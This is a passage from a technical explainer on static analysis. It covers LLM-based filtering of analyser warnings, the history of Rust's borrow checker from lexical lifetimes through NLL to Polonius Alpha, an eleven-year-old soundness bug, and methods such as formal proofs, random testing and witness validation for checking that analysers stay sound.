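The answers were doubtful too. The earlier researchers had counted a warning as important if it was gone from the code two years later and as a false alarm if it was still there, so a real bug that nobody had fixed would count as a false alarm. Kang and colleagues studied warnings from FindBugs, a Java tool that looks for suspicious patterns and isn't sound, so these filters had no soundness guarantee to lose.

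Language models are much better at reading code than those classifiers were, but they still dismiss real bugs. Li and colleagues gave the same 200 warnings to BugLens, an earlier filter in which a language model makes the decision, and to Codex, a general coding agent that could search the whole kernel source. All the systems in this comparison used GPT-5.5:

| System | What decides | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
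|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | Language model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | Language model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | Language model | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Telling Codex to be careful stopped it from dismissing seven bugs and left only one more false alarm, but it still dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs. BugLens has a higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT, at 76.5% against 71%. It dismissed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but also 14 more bugs, and its accuracy still came out higher because the test had four times as many false alarms as bugs. Someone who has to find every bug would prefer EVIDENT of the two.

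Li and colleagues also tested a version of EVIDENT in which GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nothing checked the harness. This version dismissed 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs. In eight of the nine, the model had made an input range too narrow.

In another test, EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results stayed the same, but GPT-5.5 made the final decision, with access to the kernel source. It dismissed 98 false alarms, four fewer than when Eva decided, but it also dismissed four real bugs. In three of those cases it reasoned wrongly about integer arithmetic in C, and in the fourth it overruled a correct alarm from Eva.

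## How Rust's borrow checker came to accept more valid programs

People can review and dismiss warnings from the analysers described so far, but programmers can't dismiss errors from Rust's borrow checker. If the checker cannot show that a program uses its references safely, the program doesn't compile, even if nothing is wrong with it. Rust's developers have rebuilt the checker once to reduce these false rejections, and they have been testing a second rebuild since August 2026.

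### A value may be shared or changed, but not both

A reference lets one part of a program borrow a value that belongs to another part. In Rust, `&x` creates a shared reference, which only allows reading `x`, and `&mut x` creates a mutable reference, which also allows changing it. A value may have any number of shared references or a single mutable one, but not both at once. The program cannot change a value while it might still use a shared reference to it, and while it might still use a mutable reference, it can read or change the value only through that reference.

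A short program shows what this rule prevents:

```
let first = &list[0];
list.push(7);
print(*first);
```

A list keeps its elements next to each other in memory. If there is no room for a new element, `push` copies the whole list to a larger area and frees the old one. `first` would still point into the old area, which might now contain something else. The borrow checker rejects the program because it changes the list between creating `first` and using it.

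The rule is stricter than safety requires. If the list had room for the new element, the program would run correctly but still break the rule. Rejecting it would not be a false rejection, because for the borrow checker a valid program is one that obeys the rule.

Borrowing a value creates a loan, which restricts the use of that value while the program may still use the resulting reference. The hard part is working out how long each loan lasts. Ending a loan too early could let the checker accept dangerous programs, while ending it too late makes the checker reject valid ones.

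### Loans that lasted to the end of the block

Rust's first borrow checker ended loans too late. The Rust Project's *RFC 2094*, a design proposal from 2017, explains that if a program stored a reference in a variable, the loan lasted for the variable's whole scope, usually up to the end of the block that contained it. The checker therefore rejected this valid program:

```
let mut data = vec!['a', 'b', 'c'];
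let slice = &mut data[..];
capitalize(slice);
data.push('d');        // rejected
```

The function `capitalize` changes the letters through `slice`, and nothing uses `slice` afterwards, so adding a letter to `data` is harmless. But `slice` stayed in scope until the end of the block, and the checker treated `data` as borrowed until then, so it rejected the program. The programmer could avoid this by putting the second and third lines in a block of their own.

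Branches caused similar trouble. The next program looks up a key in a table, processes the value if there is one, and otherwise inserts a default:

```
match map.get_mut(&key) {
    Some(value) => process(value),
    None => { map.insert(key, default); }
}
```

If the key is missing, `get_mut` returns `None`, so there is no reference for the insertion to invalidate. But the smallest block that contains both the lookup and the call to `process` is the whole `match`, which includes the `None` branch, so the checker rejected the insertion.

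The developers originally tied loans to blocks because they expected programmers to find this easy to reason about. According to the proposal, many users found it surprising on balance.

### Following the paths through the program

RFC 2094 proposed non-lexical lifetimes (NLL). A reference's lifetime is the set of points in a program at which the reference must remain valid, and "non-lexical" means that this set no longer depends on how the source text is divided into blocks. The example below extends one in the proposal. The variables `foo` and `bar` hold numbers, and `*p` means the value that `p` refers to.

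```
p = &foo;            // 1
if condition {       // 2
    print(*p);       // 3
    foo = 5;         // 4
    p = &bar;        // 5
}
print(*p);           // 6
```

The first checker would reject line 4, because `p` exists until the end of the surrounding block. But the program is valid. If line 4 runs, the program doesn't use the reference to `foo` after line 3, because `p` refers to `bar` by the time line 6 uses it.

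The new checker first turns the function into a control-flow graph, which records the lines that can run immediately after each line. Here, line 2 leads to line 3 or line 6, and each of the other lines leads to the next one.

It then works out where `p` is live, meaning where the program may still use `p`'s current value. `p` is live just before lines 2, 3 and 6, but not just before lines 4 and 5, because line 5 overwrites `p` before anything reads it again. So the lifetime of the reference in `p` is {2, 3, 6}.

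The checker next considers the constraints between lifetimes. Line 1 stores a reference to `foo` in `p`, so the loan of `foo` must cover every point where `p` may still hold that reference. To find these points, the checker starts just after line 1 and follows the graph for as long as it stays inside the lifetime of `p`. It reaches 2, then 3 and 6, and stops at 4. The loan of `foo` therefore has the lifetime {2, 3, 6}. The same search from line 5 gives the loan of `bar` the lifetime {6}.

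The checker now moves forward through the graph and records which loans are in force before each line. A loan starts when the program borrows the value and ends as soon as execution leaves the loan's lifetime. Where two paths meet, the checker keeps the loans from both. Finally, it compares what each line does with the loans in force:

| Line | Is `p` live just before it? | Loans in force | What the line does |
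|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | borrows `foo` |
| 2 | yes | `foo` | tests the condition |
| 3 | yes | `foo` | reads `foo` through `p` |
| 4 | no | none | changes `foo` |
| 5 | no | none | borrows `bar` |
| 6 | yes | `foo`, `bar` | reads `foo` or `bar` through `p` |

The checker allows line 3 because a shared loan permits reading, and line 4 because no loan of `foo` is in force there. If the two lines were swapped, `foo` would be changed while its loan was in force, and the checker would reject the change.

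If the programmer moved `foo = 5` to just before line 6, the checker would reject that too, because `p` still refers to `foo` if the condition is false. When the condition is in fact always true, this rejection is a false alarm, which occurs because the checker covers both branches without working out which can run.

In the earlier program with `slice`, the same steps end the loan of `data` after the call to `capitalize`, so the program can add the letter. In the program with the table, the reference from `get_mut` is live in the `Some` branch but not in the `None` branch, so the borrow checker allows the insertion.

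The borrow checker computes lifetimes much as Astrée searches for a loop invariant. It starts with empty lifetimes and adds points in the function until every constraint holds. This gives the smallest lifetimes that satisfy the constraints, and so the fewest restrictions. The checker needs no widening, because a function has only finitely many points.

### Why the shorter loans are still sound

The analysis is sound only if a loan's lifetime includes every point between the borrow and each later use of the reference. If the program uses the variable that first held the reference, that variable stays live until its last use, so the condition holds. If the program copies the reference into a second variable and uses only the copy, the first variable stops being live too early. The constraint between the two references' lifetimes then extends the loan for as long as the copy is live.

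A program can also borrow through an existing reference:

```
let p = &mut foo;
let q = &mut p;
let r = &mut **q;      // refers to foo, by way of q and p
use(*p);               // must be rejected
use(r);
```

The last direct use of `q` is on the third line. If the loan of `p` ended there, the program could change `foo` through both `p` and `r`. NLL therefore adds constraints that keep the loans of `foo` and `p` in force until the last use of `r`. According to the proposal, the compiler had a similar soundness bug in its early days.

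Some uses don't appear in the source text. When a variable goes out of scope, Rust may run a destructor, a function that cleans up after it. Discarding a plain reference does nothing, so it doesn't extend a loan. But if a variable holds a reference and has a destructor that might read it, the loan has to last until the destructor runs. The resulting error can puzzle programmers, so under the proposal the compiler points to the end of the block as the place of the later use.

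NLL needed a special rule for infinite loops. Suppose a program starts a thread that may change `foo`, keeps a guard variable whose destructor waits for the thread to finish, and then enters an endless loop that also changes `foo`. The destructor never runs, so an exact analysis would find that nothing uses the guard again and would end the loan of `foo` before the loop. The thread and the loop could then change `foo` at the same time. NLL prevents this by adding an imaginary exit to every infinite loop. The destructor runs on that path, so the loan stays in force and the checker rejects the program. According to the proposal, this way of starting threads is incorrect anyway, but the example shows that a more precise analysis can expose assumptions elsewhere.

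### Assignments and method calls

The proposal also changed what happens when a program assigns a new value to a variable that holds a mutable reference. This is common in loops that walk along a linked list, a chain of items in which each one points to the next:

```
loop {
    refs.push(&mut node.value);
    match node.next.as_mut() {
        Some(following) => node = following,
        None => return refs,
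    }
}
```

Each iteration borrows the value of the current item and then advances `node` to the next item. The old checker rejected the assignment because part of `node` was borrowed, even though assigning to `node` only changes which item it refers to and does not affect the borrowed value. NLL allows the assignment and also removes the old loan from the set of active loans, because nothing has yet borrowed from the new item.

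A separate proposal dealt with calls such as `vec.push(vec.len())`, which adds a list's length to the list. Rust creates a mutable reference to `vec` for `push` before it reads the length, so the call breaks the rule against reading a value while a mutable reference to it is still needed. The Rust Project solved this with two-phase borrows. The mutable loan starts with a reservation phase, in which the program may still read the value, and becomes an ordinary mutable loan when the call begins. The designers limited this to method calls as a cautious first step. A call like `x.push(x.pop().unwrap())` is still an error, because `pop` changes the list during the reservation.

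### From the old checker to the new one

Rust first used NLL for programs written in its 2018 edition, a version of the language that programmers choose for each project. The compiler checked programs in the older 2015 edition in migration mode. In this mode, it ran both borrow checkers and compared their results (Rust Blog, 2022).

The comparison was necessary because the old checker, besides being too strict, had accepted some programs that broke the rule. If the new checker rejected such a program, an immediate error would have broken code that people were already using, so the compiler gave a warning and accepted the program. This also meant that if the new checker wrongly rejected old code, the only result would be a warning. In the meantime, though, the compiler by design accepted programs that could be unsafe.

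By 2019, the developers had phased out the old checker except to produce better error messages, according to Huey's *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly* (2026). They removed migration mode in 2022, and NLL became the default for all code with Rust 1.63 that August.

### A reference returned on only one branch

NLL still rejected one common kind of valid program, which RFC 2094 had listed as problem case 3. Huey gives the usual example, here with simplified types:

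```
fn get_mut_or_default<'r>(map: &'r mut Map, key: Key)
        -> &'r mut Value {
    match map.get_mut(&key) {
        Some(value) => value,
        None => {
            map.insert(key, Value::default());   // rejected
            map.get_mut(&key).unwrap()
        }
    }
}
```

The function looks up a key in a table and returns a mutable reference to the key's value. If the key is missing, it inserts a default value and returns a reference to that. The `'r` in the first two lines names a lifetime. It means that the table stays borrowed for as long as the caller uses the returned reference.

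Unlike the earlier table program, this one returns the reference from the `Some` branch. The loan from the first `get_mut` must therefore last until the caller has finished with the value, after the function returns. The `None` branch has no reference to return, so the loan could end immediately there.

RFC 2094 would have accepted this function, because its constraints apply only from the point where they arise, which here is in the `Some` branch. But the developers deferred this case, and the released version of NLL treats constraints between lifetimes as if they applied everywhere in the function. Because the loan has to last for `'r` on one branch, the checker keeps it in force on the other branch too and rejects the insertion.

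A flow-sensitive analysis keeps separate facts for separate points of the program. NLL is flow-sensitive about which variables are live and which loans are in force, but not about the constraints between lifetimes. Earlier traces such as the one with `foo` and `bar` would give the same result if the constraints were flow-sensitive too, because they don't depend on where a constraint begins.

The obvious way to get the function accepted is to test first whether the table contains the key and call `get_mut` only if it does. This makes the function slower, because a successful search takes two lookups instead of one. Rust's standard tables now have an `entry` function that handles this case efficiently, and RFC 2094 reports that it was developed partly because of this limitation of the checker. Other data structures may not have such a function.

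### Tracking loans instead of stretches of code

In April 2018, before NLL had reached ordinary users, *An alias-based formulation of the borrow checker* (Matsakis, 2018) proposed a different analysis, later named Polonius. Polonius describes a reference by the loans it may have come from, whereas NLL describes it by the points in the program where it has to be valid. In Polonius, a reference stops being valid when the program breaks the terms of any of those loans, for example by changing a value while it is borrowed through a shared reference.

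Matsakis explains the idea with a program like this one, where `v` is an empty list of references and `x` is a number:

```
let r = &mut v;      // loan 1
let p = &x;          // loan 2
r.push(p);
x += 1;              // must be rejected
take(v);
```

The third line puts `p` into the list `v`, so from then on the references in `v` may have come from loan 2. The next line changes `x`, which breaks the terms of loan 2. Since the last line still uses `v`, the program is invalid. The checker detects the error even though `x` and `v` never appear on the same line.

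Matsakis acknowledges that this change of view would make little difference to programmers on its own. The gain comes from keeping a separate set of loans for each point in the program. In `get_mut_or_default`, the `Some` branch returns a reference that comes from the first loan of the table. In the `None` branch, the insertion breaks that loan's terms, but the function is valid because the program will not use any reference from the loan again.

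Matsakis built a prototype that passed all of NLL's tests and accepted some valid programs that NLL rejected. It was slower than NLL, but he had not yet tried to optimise it and expected large improvements, which did not come. Huey reports that Polonius was generally slower than NLL, and so much slower on certain programs that the developers could not release it. Several attempts over the following years failed to solve the main problems.

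Keeping everything separate can take a lot of computation, because the checker has to track which lifetimes are related, and this can differ from point to point. A function with 1,000 lifetimes has about a million pairs, so if it also has 1,000 points, there could be up to a billion facts to record. Real functions need far fewer, but the worst cases matter because a compiler has to handle any program. Astrée's designers faced a similar problem with octagons and solved it by relating variables only within small packs.

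### What Polonius Alpha accepts

In 2023 Rust's developers found a way to get most of the benefit by extending NLL instead of replacing it, an approach they call Polonius Alpha. The Rust Project's *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha*, a plan for 2026, describes it as a search through a graph that combines the program's control flow with the constraints between lifetimes.

For each loan, the checker can follow the reference through this graph, from line to line and from variable to variable. The loan stays in force at a point only if this search reaches a lifetime that is live there. In `get_mut_or_default`, the search follows the first loan through the `Some` branch to the caller. It finds no live lifetime in the `None` branch, so the loan ends there and the function may insert the default value.

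An even smaller function, adapted from one of Huey's examples, is also accepted by Polonius Alpha but not by NLL:

```
fn pick(x: &mut u8, flag: bool) -> &mut u8 {
    let y = &mut *x;
    if flag { y } else { x }
}
```

Suppose a function borrows from `x` to create `y`, then returns `y` in one branch and `x` in the other. Because `y` is returned, the loan must outlast the function call. Non-lexical lifetimes (NLL) applies this requirement to both branches, so it rejects the use of `x` in the second branch even though that branch never uses `y`.

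The plan also includes a pattern that programmers could not write at all under NLL, a filter for a lending iterator. An iterator hands out items one at a time, and a lending iterator hands out items that borrow from the iterator itself, for instance because it reuses one block of memory for each item. The filter has to fetch an item, return it if it passes a test, and otherwise fetch the next one. It returns the item on only one branch, but NLL treats the iterator as still borrowed on the other branch too and rejects the next fetch. Polonius Alpha accepts the filter.

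According to the plan, Polonius Alpha accepts everything that NLL accepts and resolves most of the open reports of rejected valid programs that the developers had deferred to Polonius. Those reports probably include the most common problems, but they are not a random sample of the valid programs that Rust rejects.

### What it still rejects

Polonius Alpha is less precise than the original Polonius in some cases. Huey's example again walks along a linked list, which starts at `b`:

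```
let mut p = &mut b;
while let Some(now) = p {
    if condition {
        p = &mut now.next;
    }
}
```

Each iteration borrows the current item through `p` and calls it `now`. If the condition is true, `p` moves to the next item. If it is false, `p` stays put, and the program doesn't use `now` again before the next iteration borrows the item again. Both paths are safe, but to prove this, the checker has to keep the facts about the two paths separate when they meet at the start of the loop. Polonius Alpha doesn't fully do this, so it rejects the program, as NLL does. The original Polonius accepts it.

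The plan describes such cases as rarer than the ones Polonius Alpha fixes. In 2025 the Rust Project had called Polonius Alpha "less powerful than we hoped" but considered it worth releasing because it scaled better than the original. Huey reports that Polonius Alpha accepts some programs that the original rejects, so neither method is better on every program.

### What the extra precision costs

The 2026 plan allows a slowdown of 10 to 20% in exchange for the extra precision. To measure the actual slowdown, the developers compiled the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages with NLL and with Polonius Alpha, counting only the time to compile each package itself, not its dependencies.

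Huey reports relatively few significant slowdowns, most of them small. A slowdown counted as significant if it exceeded 1%, with more allowance for packages that compile in under 30 seconds. In the worst case, compilation took two to three times as long. That case came from outside the 10,000 packages, in a group chosen because they create many loans.

These results suggest that most programmers would hardly notice the difference, although a few would. Astrée's more precise treatment of filters made the whole analysis faster, but Polonius Alpha gets no comparable speedup because it always does at least as much work as NLL.

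### Not yet in regular releases

On 4 August 2026 the developers switched on Polonius Alpha by default in nightly Rust, the experimental version of the compiler that they rebuild every day. They wanted users to look for slowdowns, confusing error messages and unsound results. The plan for 2026 had listed one known soundness problem, but by August Huey knew of none. The stable version still used NLL.

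Huey wrote that the developers aimed to make Polonius Alpha part of stable Rust before the end of 2026. The rustc-dev-guide's *Pre-stabilization testing of new solver and polonius alpha on CI* gives the same target.

By early December there was no sign that this had happened. The Rust Blog (2026) doesn't list Polonius Alpha among the main features of Rust 1.100.0, released on 12 November. It is also missing from the compiler changes reported in This Week in Rust (2026) on 25 November and in the 2 December issue. The next version, 1.101.0, is due on 24 December, according to *Rust Versions* on releases.rs. New versions come out every six weeks, so if 1.101.0 doesn't include Polonius Alpha, stable Rust cannot have it before 2027.

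The developers have no concrete plans to make the checker more precise after that. Huey explains that Polonius Alpha solves the problems programmers meet most often and that the team has other priorities.

### How this differs from tuning Astrée

Rust's developers had different goals from Astrée's but used some of the same repairs. Both teams gained precision by analysing cases separately for longer, and both took an analysis that needed too much computation and made it practical by keeping only the part that helped most.

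Astrée's designers could add a domain just for the digital filters in one family of programs. Rust's developers have to improve the borrow checker for all Rust programs, so they look for patterns that many programmers run into, such as returning a reference on one branch. A special rule for one company's programs would complicate the language for everyone else.

Users also have less influence on the analysis. An Airbus engineer can tell Astrée to treat the values of one variable separately, but a Rust programmer has no such setting. Programmers do guide the checker by writing lifetimes such as `'r` in the first line of a function, but the checker verifies these, so a wrong one leads to a rejection rather than an unsound result. Programmers introduce trusted facts through code they mark as `unsafe`, where they are responsible for some of the safety conditions.

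The borrow checker also has to be predictable. Astrée's automatic choices can cause a new alarm after a small change to a program, and an engineer can then adjust the settings. If a compiler behaved like this, a program could stop compiling because of a change elsewhere, possibly in a library that another team maintains. Rust limits this risk by checking each function separately, using only the declared types of the functions that function calls.

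This limit causes false rejections of its own. RFC 2094 gives an example with an object that has two fields, `a` and `b`:

```
let a = self.get_a();     // only reads field a
self.inc_b();             // only changes field b: rejected
use(a);
```

The two functions never access the same field, so they can't conflict. But their declarations show only that `get_a` borrows the object and `inc_b` changes it. A whole-program analysis like Astrée's could accept this code by looking inside both functions. Whether the code was accepted would then depend on details that the library's developer may later change. Polonius Alpha has the same limit because it still analyses one function at a time.

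Greater precision made the rules more complex, but it also made the error messages easier to follow. Under NLL, an error message can point to three places: where the program borrows the value, where it breaks the loan's terms, and where it later uses the reference. The old checker's messages usually left out the later use, and sometimes there wasn't one. RFC 2094 argues that programmers already understand how execution moves through their code, so they can follow this explanation without learning how the checker computes lifetimes.

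The two projects also need different amounts of precision. Airbus had to resolve every alarm, whereas a Rust programmer can usually rewrite a rejected program. The new version gets the same guarantee as any other program that compiles. Rewriting takes some time and may add an extra lookup, but the checker can be useful without eliminating false rejections.

False rejections are hard to count because programmers rewrite rejected code. Astrée's designers could run a new version on the same program and count the remaining alarms. The 10,000 packages that Rust's developers tested, however, had all been written to satisfy the existing checker. They are a good test of speed and of whether the new checker still accepts old code, but they cannot be used to count the valid programs that people abandoned or rewrote before publishing.

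## Checking that the guarantee survived the tuning

The number of alarms falls when an analyser becomes more precise, but it also falls when the analyser starts missing errors, so an engineer cannot tell from the count alone which happened. Rust's developers have the same problem, since a borrow checker that accepts more programs may have started to accept invalid ones. People notice false alarms because they have to deal with them, but a missed error goes unnoticed until something fails.

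### How a sound checker becomes unsound

The method itself may be wrong, even if it has a written proof. Polonius Alpha ends a loan once no live lifetime depends on it, so it must correctly identify which lifetimes are live. The soundness problem mentioned in the Rust Project's plan for 2026 concerned opaque types, which hide what a value contains from the code that uses it. Presumably, such a value could still hold a reference whose lifetime looked dead, and the checker would then end the loan too early. People usually find flaws in a method by constructing an awkward program, and the best protection is a computer-checked proof.

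A sound method doesn't help if the code implements it incorrectly. A programmer may forget a check or round a bound in the wrong direction. Such a bug shows up when a real execution does something the analyser had ruled out, so developers look for it with tests and other tools.

The analyser's output does not show when a trusted fact, such as a sensor range, is wrong. Only someone who knows the hardware, or a measurement from it, can reveal the mistake.

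Finally, the program may break an assumption that the tool makes about every program. Astrée's allowance for rounding, for example, depends on how the computer rounds. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, which can give a slightly different result. An analyser can reject source code it doesn't support, as Astrée does with recursion, but it cannot check which compiler or processor people will use later.

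### An eleven-year-old gap in Rust's checks

On 13 October 2026 the user jsnell, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, reported a short program that reads freed memory although it contains no `unsafe` code. The compiler should have rejected it. In simplified form, the program is

```
struct Q<T: 'static>(Option<T>);
// Q's destructor saves its contents in a global list

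{
    let text = String::from("hello");
    let mut q = Q(None);
    q.0 = Some(&text);     // the compiler should reject this
}
print(global_list[0]);
```

Data with the lifetime `'static` stays valid until the program ends, so the first line means that `Q` may not hold a reference to anything temporary. `text` is temporary because Rust frees it at the end of the block, but the compiler lets the program store a reference to it in `q`.

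Rust destroys variables in reverse order, so it destroys `q` first. Its destructor copies the reference into the global list, which is allowed because `Q` is declared to hold a reference that will stay valid. Rust then frees `text`, leaving the list with a reference to freed memory. According to Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, jsnell's program printed a row of X's. They came from a string that the program created later, most likely in the same memory.

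The global list isn't essential. *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет* (shdown, 2026), a Russian forum post, gives a version in which the destructor passes the reference to a function that stores it in an ordinary variable outside the block. shdown points out that soundness bugs in the borrow checker are not unusual, but most need far more contorted code.

The cause is not certain. To accept the assignment, the compiler must match the type of `q` with the type of the new value. One contributor to the discussion, maxdexh, suggested that this matching step generally doesn't check the type's lifetime requirements, and supported this by triggering the bug with two values in one array and no assignment. If maxdexh is right, a fix that covers only assignments to fields would miss other cases of the bug.

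The bug is older than non-lexical lifetimes, so rebuilding the borrow checker didn't cause it. Owen reports that one variant has compiled since Rust 1.18, from 2017, and that another reads freed memory in versions as old as 1.4. The rebuild didn't fix the bug either, since jsnell also reproduced it on nightly Rust, where Polonius Alpha was already on by default.

Comparing a new checker with the old one, as Rust's migration mode did, finds only programs on which the two disagree. It cannot reveal this error, because both checkers were wrong in the same way.

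The Rust project gave the bug high priority but not its highest, reasoning that a bug nobody had found in 11 years can't be easy to hit and that exploiting it takes a deliberately malicious destructor. This is a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't help anyone who runs Rust code from strangers and relies on the absence of `unsafe` to keep that code away from other data, since the method is now public. On 14 October there was no fix and no date for one. Another forum user posted an even shorter version of the program on 10 November, without saying which compiler version it was for. It is unclear whether a fix has reached stable Rust since then.

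### When the code that the checker trusts is wrong

Rust's standard library contains a lot of `unsafe` code inside functions that ordinary programs can call safely. The borrow checker assumes, without checking, that these functions behave as declared.

Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several cases in which that trust was misplaced. Bae works at Microsoft's FORGE Lab, which searched the library with an AI-based vulnerability scanner called Hyenas. In some of the cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour, meaning that the language sets no limit on what happens next. Bae sorts the bugs by what the `unsafe` code had wrongly relied on:

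- Some of it trusted other code not to panic. A panic is Rust's way of abandoning a computation after an error, and it runs destructors on the way out. If a function has moved a value but not yet recorded the move, for example, two destructors may free the same memory.
- Some of it trusted code supplied by the user to be correct. A user can write a collection that announces five elements and then delivers six. If the library reserved room for five and doesn't count, it writes past the end.
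- Some of it trusted the underlying system, for instance to return only values that its documentation allows.

The errors were in the information the borrow checker was given, so a better checker would not have found these bugs. Bae concludes that even the first two patterns, which Rust programmers know well, remain hard to avoid.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Jourdan, Laporte and colleagues used one called Coq to build Verasco, an analyser for C, which they presented in *A Formally-Verified C Static Analyzer* (2015). They proved that if Verasco raises no alarm on a program, no execution of that program has a run-time error. The proof includes the soundness condition for every transfer function. If a developer sharpened the rule for X − 0.2 * X and forgot about rounding, Coq would reject the proof.

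Verasco works with CompCert, a C compiler that also has a machine-checked proof. The guarantee therefore extends to the compiled program, whereas an analysis of C source alone depends on the compiler being correct.

Verasco's code for the difficult polyhedra calculations needs no proof, because it attaches a certificate to each result and a small proved program checks the certificate. Developers can then make the calculations faster or cleverer without changing the proof. Astrée divides the work in a similar way when it guesses thresholds and then runs a pass to test them.

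The theorem doesn't establish that the analyser is precise, and it relies on both the formal definition of C and Coq being correct. No proof about the analyser can show that the switch on a particular control panel has eight positions.

Verasco has intervals, octagons and polyhedra but no counterpart to Astrée's ellipses, so it would probably raise many alarms on the digital filters in flight-control code. Like Astrée's early versions, it doesn't support recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Its developers tested it on programs far smaller than the A340's 132,000-line program, so its speed can't be fairly compared with Astrée's.

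Jung, Jourdan and colleagues did similar work for Rust in *RustBelt* (2018). They defined a small language with Rust's main rules about ownership and borrowing, and proved in Coq that a program that obeys the rules cannot misuse memory. They also worked out what a library with `unsafe` code has to satisfy for this to stay true, and proved that several important parts of the standard library satisfy it. In the process they found a bug in Rust that had let threads share a certain lock-related object in cases where this was not safe.

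RustBelt is a proof about Rust's rules, not its compiler, so it cannot guarantee that the compiler performs every check the rules require. Its small language also leaves out panic unwinding and the automatic running of destructors, among other things. Those two omissions matter here because the bug that jsnell reported needs a destructor to do any harm, and one of Bae's three patterns concerns panics.

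The Rust project is also building a-mir-formality, a formal model of the language's type system. The Rust Blog's *Project goals update* (2026) lists borrow checking in this model as a goal for the period that ended in April, and the plan for Polonius Alpha continues the work. The developers want to use the model as an oracle by giving the same program to it and to the real compiler. If one accepts the program and the other doesn't, at least one of them is wrong.

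This would catch a check that the compiler's developers forgot, if the model's writers remembered it. But if the model's rules are themselves unsound, the compiler can match the model on every program and still accept dangerous ones. The project also plans to put the resulting specification into Rust's reference manual, where more people would read the rules and could object to them.

### Testing the checker against real executions

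Proving an analyser sound takes years, and most analysers have no such proof. Their developers can still test them without knowing the exact range, because a single execution that produces a value outside the computed range shows that the result is unsound.

Developers can automate this check with a generator that writes random C programs. The programs take no input, so each has only one possible execution. The tester compiles a program, runs it, and compares the real values with the analyser's descriptions of them.

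In *Testing Static Analyzers with Randomly Generated Programs* (2012), Cuoq, Monate and colleagues did this with Frama-C, the platform that includes Eva. They found and fixed fifty bugs, even though Frama-C was already fairly mature. Fewer than fifty were soundness bugs, because the total covers several parts of the platform and includes faults that could not have hidden an error. The figure is also old and comes from one tool, so it is weak evidence about the bugs in today's analysers, but it shows that an analyser can still have many bugs after years of ordinary use.

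Random programs rarely contain anything like a digital filter, so they would hardly test a domain built for one. The program the analyser was tuned for is a better test. Engineers already run it on test benches and in test flights, so they can check whether every recorded value satisfies the invariant that the analyser printed.

To test the alarms directly, the developers keep a collection of faulty programs for each kind of error and check after every change that the analyser still warns about all of them. Rust's equivalent is a set of programs that the compiler must reject. The plan for Polonius Alpha also includes new tests based on old reports of valid programs that NLL rejects. These tests measure precision rather than soundness, because a checker that accepted every program would pass them.

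The same is true of crater runs, in which Rust's developers recompile public packages with a new compiler version and look for packages that no longer build. Polonius Alpha passed these runs, but that is almost no evidence of its soundness. The runs are more informative when the developers close a soundness gap, such as the one in October, because they then show how much published code depended on the gap.

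### Letting a second tool check the invariants

Developers test an analyser on sample programs, but an engineer wants to know whether its result for a particular program is right. One way to check is to have the analyser output its invariants, known as a correctness witness, and check them with a different tool.

Saan, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Correctness Witness Validation by Abstract Interpretation*, describe how an abstract interpreter can do this without trusting the witness. Their example is a countdown:

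```
x := 40
while x != 0:
    x := x − 1
```

An interval analysis with basic widening fails here on its own. When the range grows from [40, 40] to [39, 40], widening replaces the lower bound with −∞, giving (−∞, 40], and narrowing can't restore a finite bound.

Suppose that another tool supplies the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 40. When the analyser reaches the loop with [40, 40], it enlarges this range as far as the invariant allows, to [0, 40]. It then analyses one iteration. The test removes 0, and the subtraction turns [1, 40] into [0, 39]. This lies inside [0, 40], so the analyser has confirmed the invariant without widening.

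Saan and colleagues call the enlarging step "unassume" because it is the reverse of trusting a fact, which shrinks the analyser's description and may remove real states. Unassume only adds states, so a wrong invariant cannot make the result unsound. If the other tool had supplied the invariant 10 ≤ x ≤ 40, the analyser would have enlarged the range to [10, 40], found that one iteration leads to [9, 39], and continued its search. The result would still have been sound but would not have confirmed the invariant.

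A failed check doesn't prove the first tool wrong. Suppose an integer x is 1 or 2 and the witness contains the statement "x = 1 or x = 2". An interval analysis that has found [1, 2] can't confirm either half of the statement by itself, so its result is inconclusive. It can confirm the equivalent statement 1 ≤ x ≤ 2.

With hand-written invariants, the method reduced computing time for multithreaded programs by 7 to 47%. With invariants from model checkers, which explore a program's possible states, the analyser proved properties it could not prove alone. The same technique can therefore remove false alarms and check another tool's results.

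Such checks were still uncommon in 2023. All the tools that validated correctness witnesses at that year's Software Verification Competition were model checkers, and its organiser complained that many results had no independent confirmation. The competition also scored only whether the validator could re-establish the final verdict, not whether every invariant in the witness was true.

The second tool protects against bugs in the first only if the two don't share the faulty code. It doesn't protect against a false input range, because an engineer would give both tools the same range.

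### What aviation rules ask for

Aviation authorities judge airborne software by the DO-178C standard, whose supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, including sound static analysis. Under these rules, an analysis can replace some of the reviews and tests otherwise required of the developer.

In return, DO-333 requires the developer to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of an input or the behaviour of the target computer. An engineer who has used a trusted fact to silence an alarm must therefore justify that fact to the authorities.

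If developers use the tool's output in place of an activity that the standard requires, they have to qualify the tool separately by showing that it meets its stated requirements in the setting where they use it. If they analyse source code to avoid testing the compiled program for some property, they also have to show that compilation preserves that property. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory, and these may catch a wrong assumption about the hardware.

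### What to recheck after each change

How much an engineer has to recheck depends on what the change could have broken:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A threshold, a partitioning directive or a new pack | That the setting really is a hint. Then rerun the analysis. |
| A sharper transfer function or a new domain | The soundness proof, including rounding. Then rerun the random tests and the programs with known errors. |
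| A new exchange of information between domains | That it never removes a state that both descriptions allow. Compare the new invariants with recorded values. |
| A stand-in for a function | That it allows every result the original can return, including error codes. |
| A new version of the analyser | That old settings still mean the same, and why each missing alarm has gone. |
| A new compiler, a new processor or longer running times | Every assumption, even if the source code is unchanged. |

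A useful check after any of these changes is to plant an obvious error, such as a division by zero, near where alarms have disappeared. If the analyser doesn't warn about the error, it probably treats that code as unreachable, in which case the missing alarms don't show that the code is safe.

Trusted facts need an audit of their own:

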